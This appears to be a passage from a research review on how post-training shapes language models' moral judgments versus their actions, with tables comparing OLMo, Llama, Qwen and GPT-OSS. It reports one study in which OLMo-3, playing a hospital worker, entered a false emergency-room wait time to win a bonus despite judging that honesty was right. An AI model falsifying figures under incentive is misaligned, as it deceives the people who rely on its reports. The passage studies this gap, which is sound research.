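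One-word tests can also be unfair to base models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) had models judge Reddit posts by answering only "YTA" or "NTA". The base checkpoints almost always gave the same label, whatever the post was about. A partly trained version of SmolLM3, a small open model, gave no usable verdicts. If later training fixes this, the model may have learned how to answer rather than how to tell right from wrong.

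### What is right, what people do and what the model does

A post-trained model's own moral verdict can differ from what it predicts people would do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* tests this with cases in which a witness knows who committed a crime. The crimes range from minor to critical, and the culprit ranges from a stranger to a family member. Six models answered three questions about each case: "Is it right to report it?", "Do people report it?" and "Do you report it?"

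On average, the models rated reporting as right more than 90% of the time and answered that they would report at about the same rate. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and less often the closer the witness was to the offender. When the witness's best friend was burgling a house, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting was right but that loyalty would stop people from doing it. A model can therefore predict that loyalty will influence people and still give it little weight in its own choices.

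The predictions may be inaccurate. Four annotators checked 80 of the cases, but they judged whether each crime should be reported, not whether people would report it. "Do you report it?" is also an odd question for a chatbot, because it has no friends or family. Its answer is only a stated intention.

Post-training may affect how far a model's predictions of what people do diverge from its judgments of what is right. Across four post-trained versions of OLMo, the rate of predicting that people would report ranged from 11% to 78%, and the rate of judging reporting right ranged from 58% to 99%. One version predicted reporting more often than it judged reporting right. But the four versions differ in size as well as in training, so the cause is unclear.

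*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares a model's judgment of what a character should do with what the model does when it plays that character. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes. The hospital gets a bonus if the figure is below 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. OLMo-3 judged that Dana should enter the true figure. When told "You are Dana", it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

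In 19% of the scenarios selected because OLMo-3's choices were mixed or contradicted its judgment, the model usually acted against its judgment. With the incentive removed, it did so in 10%. The incentive therefore doesn't explain all of the gap between judgment and choice, and part of it may arise because the model reasoned before judging but chose immediately.

A fairer comparison between models uses all 586 scenarios, with both answers given without reasoning. The middle column below shows how many percentage points the incentive added to the gap between how often a model chose the wrongful option and how often it judged that option right. The last column is a check that the test can detect a large gap.

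| Model | Added by the incentive (95% interval) | Gap when ordered to do wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 1.8 (0.8 to 2.9) | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's post-training | 2.8 (2.0 to 3.6) | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 post-training | 0.1 (−0.7 to 1.0) | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.8 (−2.3 to 0.9) | 51.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, without reasoning | −0.1 (−1.1 to 0.8) | 50.1 |

The two Llama rows are the most informative because both models started from the same base model. Only Meta's version showed a clear effect, while Tulu 3 showed no effect even after instruction tuning alone. The post-training recipe must therefore influence whether a model acts on its own judgment under pressure. The effect is small, though, and the experiment doesn't show whether Meta's recipe created the gap or Tulu 3's removed it.

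Separately, preference training with DPO made OLMo-3 and Tulu 3 lean 1.1 and 1.7 points further toward the wrongful but advantageous option when acting, relative to judging, even when the scenario offered no incentive.

The prompt format can also distort comparisons of models before and after post-training. With no incentive present, OLMo-3 appeared more cautious when acting than when judging if prompted in plain text, but less cautious if prompted in its proper chat format. Meta's Llama did not show this reversal. In comparisons that give every model plain text, including Liga and colleagues', an effect of the format could therefore be mistaken for an effect of training.

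Reasoning about the stakes before acting brought the models' choices closer to their judgments. Compared with restating the situation, it lowered the probability of the wrongful option by 35 points in Meta's Llama and 8 points in OLMo-3, whose reasoning was usually cut short. This suggests that the models had relevant moral information that they didn't fully use when choosing immediately. But part of the effect may just be that reasoning draws attention to rules. In another set of scenarios, where following an approval procedure would harm an absent third party, reasoning made both models less likely to break the rule to prevent the harm.

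### When training lowers moral scores

Post-training sometimes makes models worse at moral questions, which it shouldn't do if it only selects among existing distinctions. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), reinforcement learning meant to improve moral behavior reduced a 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the ETHICS benchmark from 78.0% to 66.5%. Formatting errors can't explain the drop, because the model's yes-or-no answers changed. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that instruction tuning for helpfulness lowered scores on a test of moral reasoning by 25.5 points, although it made the model better at acknowledging uncertainty.

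Neither result proves that the model lost the ability to make a moral distinction. A model that becomes more likely to call acts wrong can misjudge more of them while still ranking the acts from best to worst just as well. A score for written reasoning can also fall because the replies leave out considerations that the model would recognize if asked.

Dierking and colleagues found that heavy one-sided training damages recognition. This finding is harder to dismiss because they asked the models directly which answer fitted each view. The models recovered quickly after retraining, which suggests that much of the information had survived. But the retraining supplied the correct answers, so it may have retaught some of it.

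Prompting can produce some of the apparent effects of training. In De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' experiment, four worked examples in the prompt made the original Gemma model's verdicts steadier than reinforcement learning did. Reversing the options changed 2.1% of verdicts with the examples and 6.6% after reinforcement learning. This is what we would expect if training selects among behaviors the model already has, at least for a habit such as answering firmly.

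The selection hypothesis explains broad moral categories better than the teaching hypothesis. But post-training also creates new behavior, such as refusal, and changes how strongly moral information affects a model's choices. Strong one-sided training can make some of that information hard to elicit, and may destroy part of it.

The studies of model internals don't establish whether models represent how much people disagree about a dilemma. A direction for loyalty can identify a post about betrayal without encoding whether 5% or 45% of people would excuse it. To find out whether post-training preserves that information, researchers could train probes to predict the human split on individual dilemmas, then compare matched pairs of base and post-trained models on dilemmas the probes hadn't seen.
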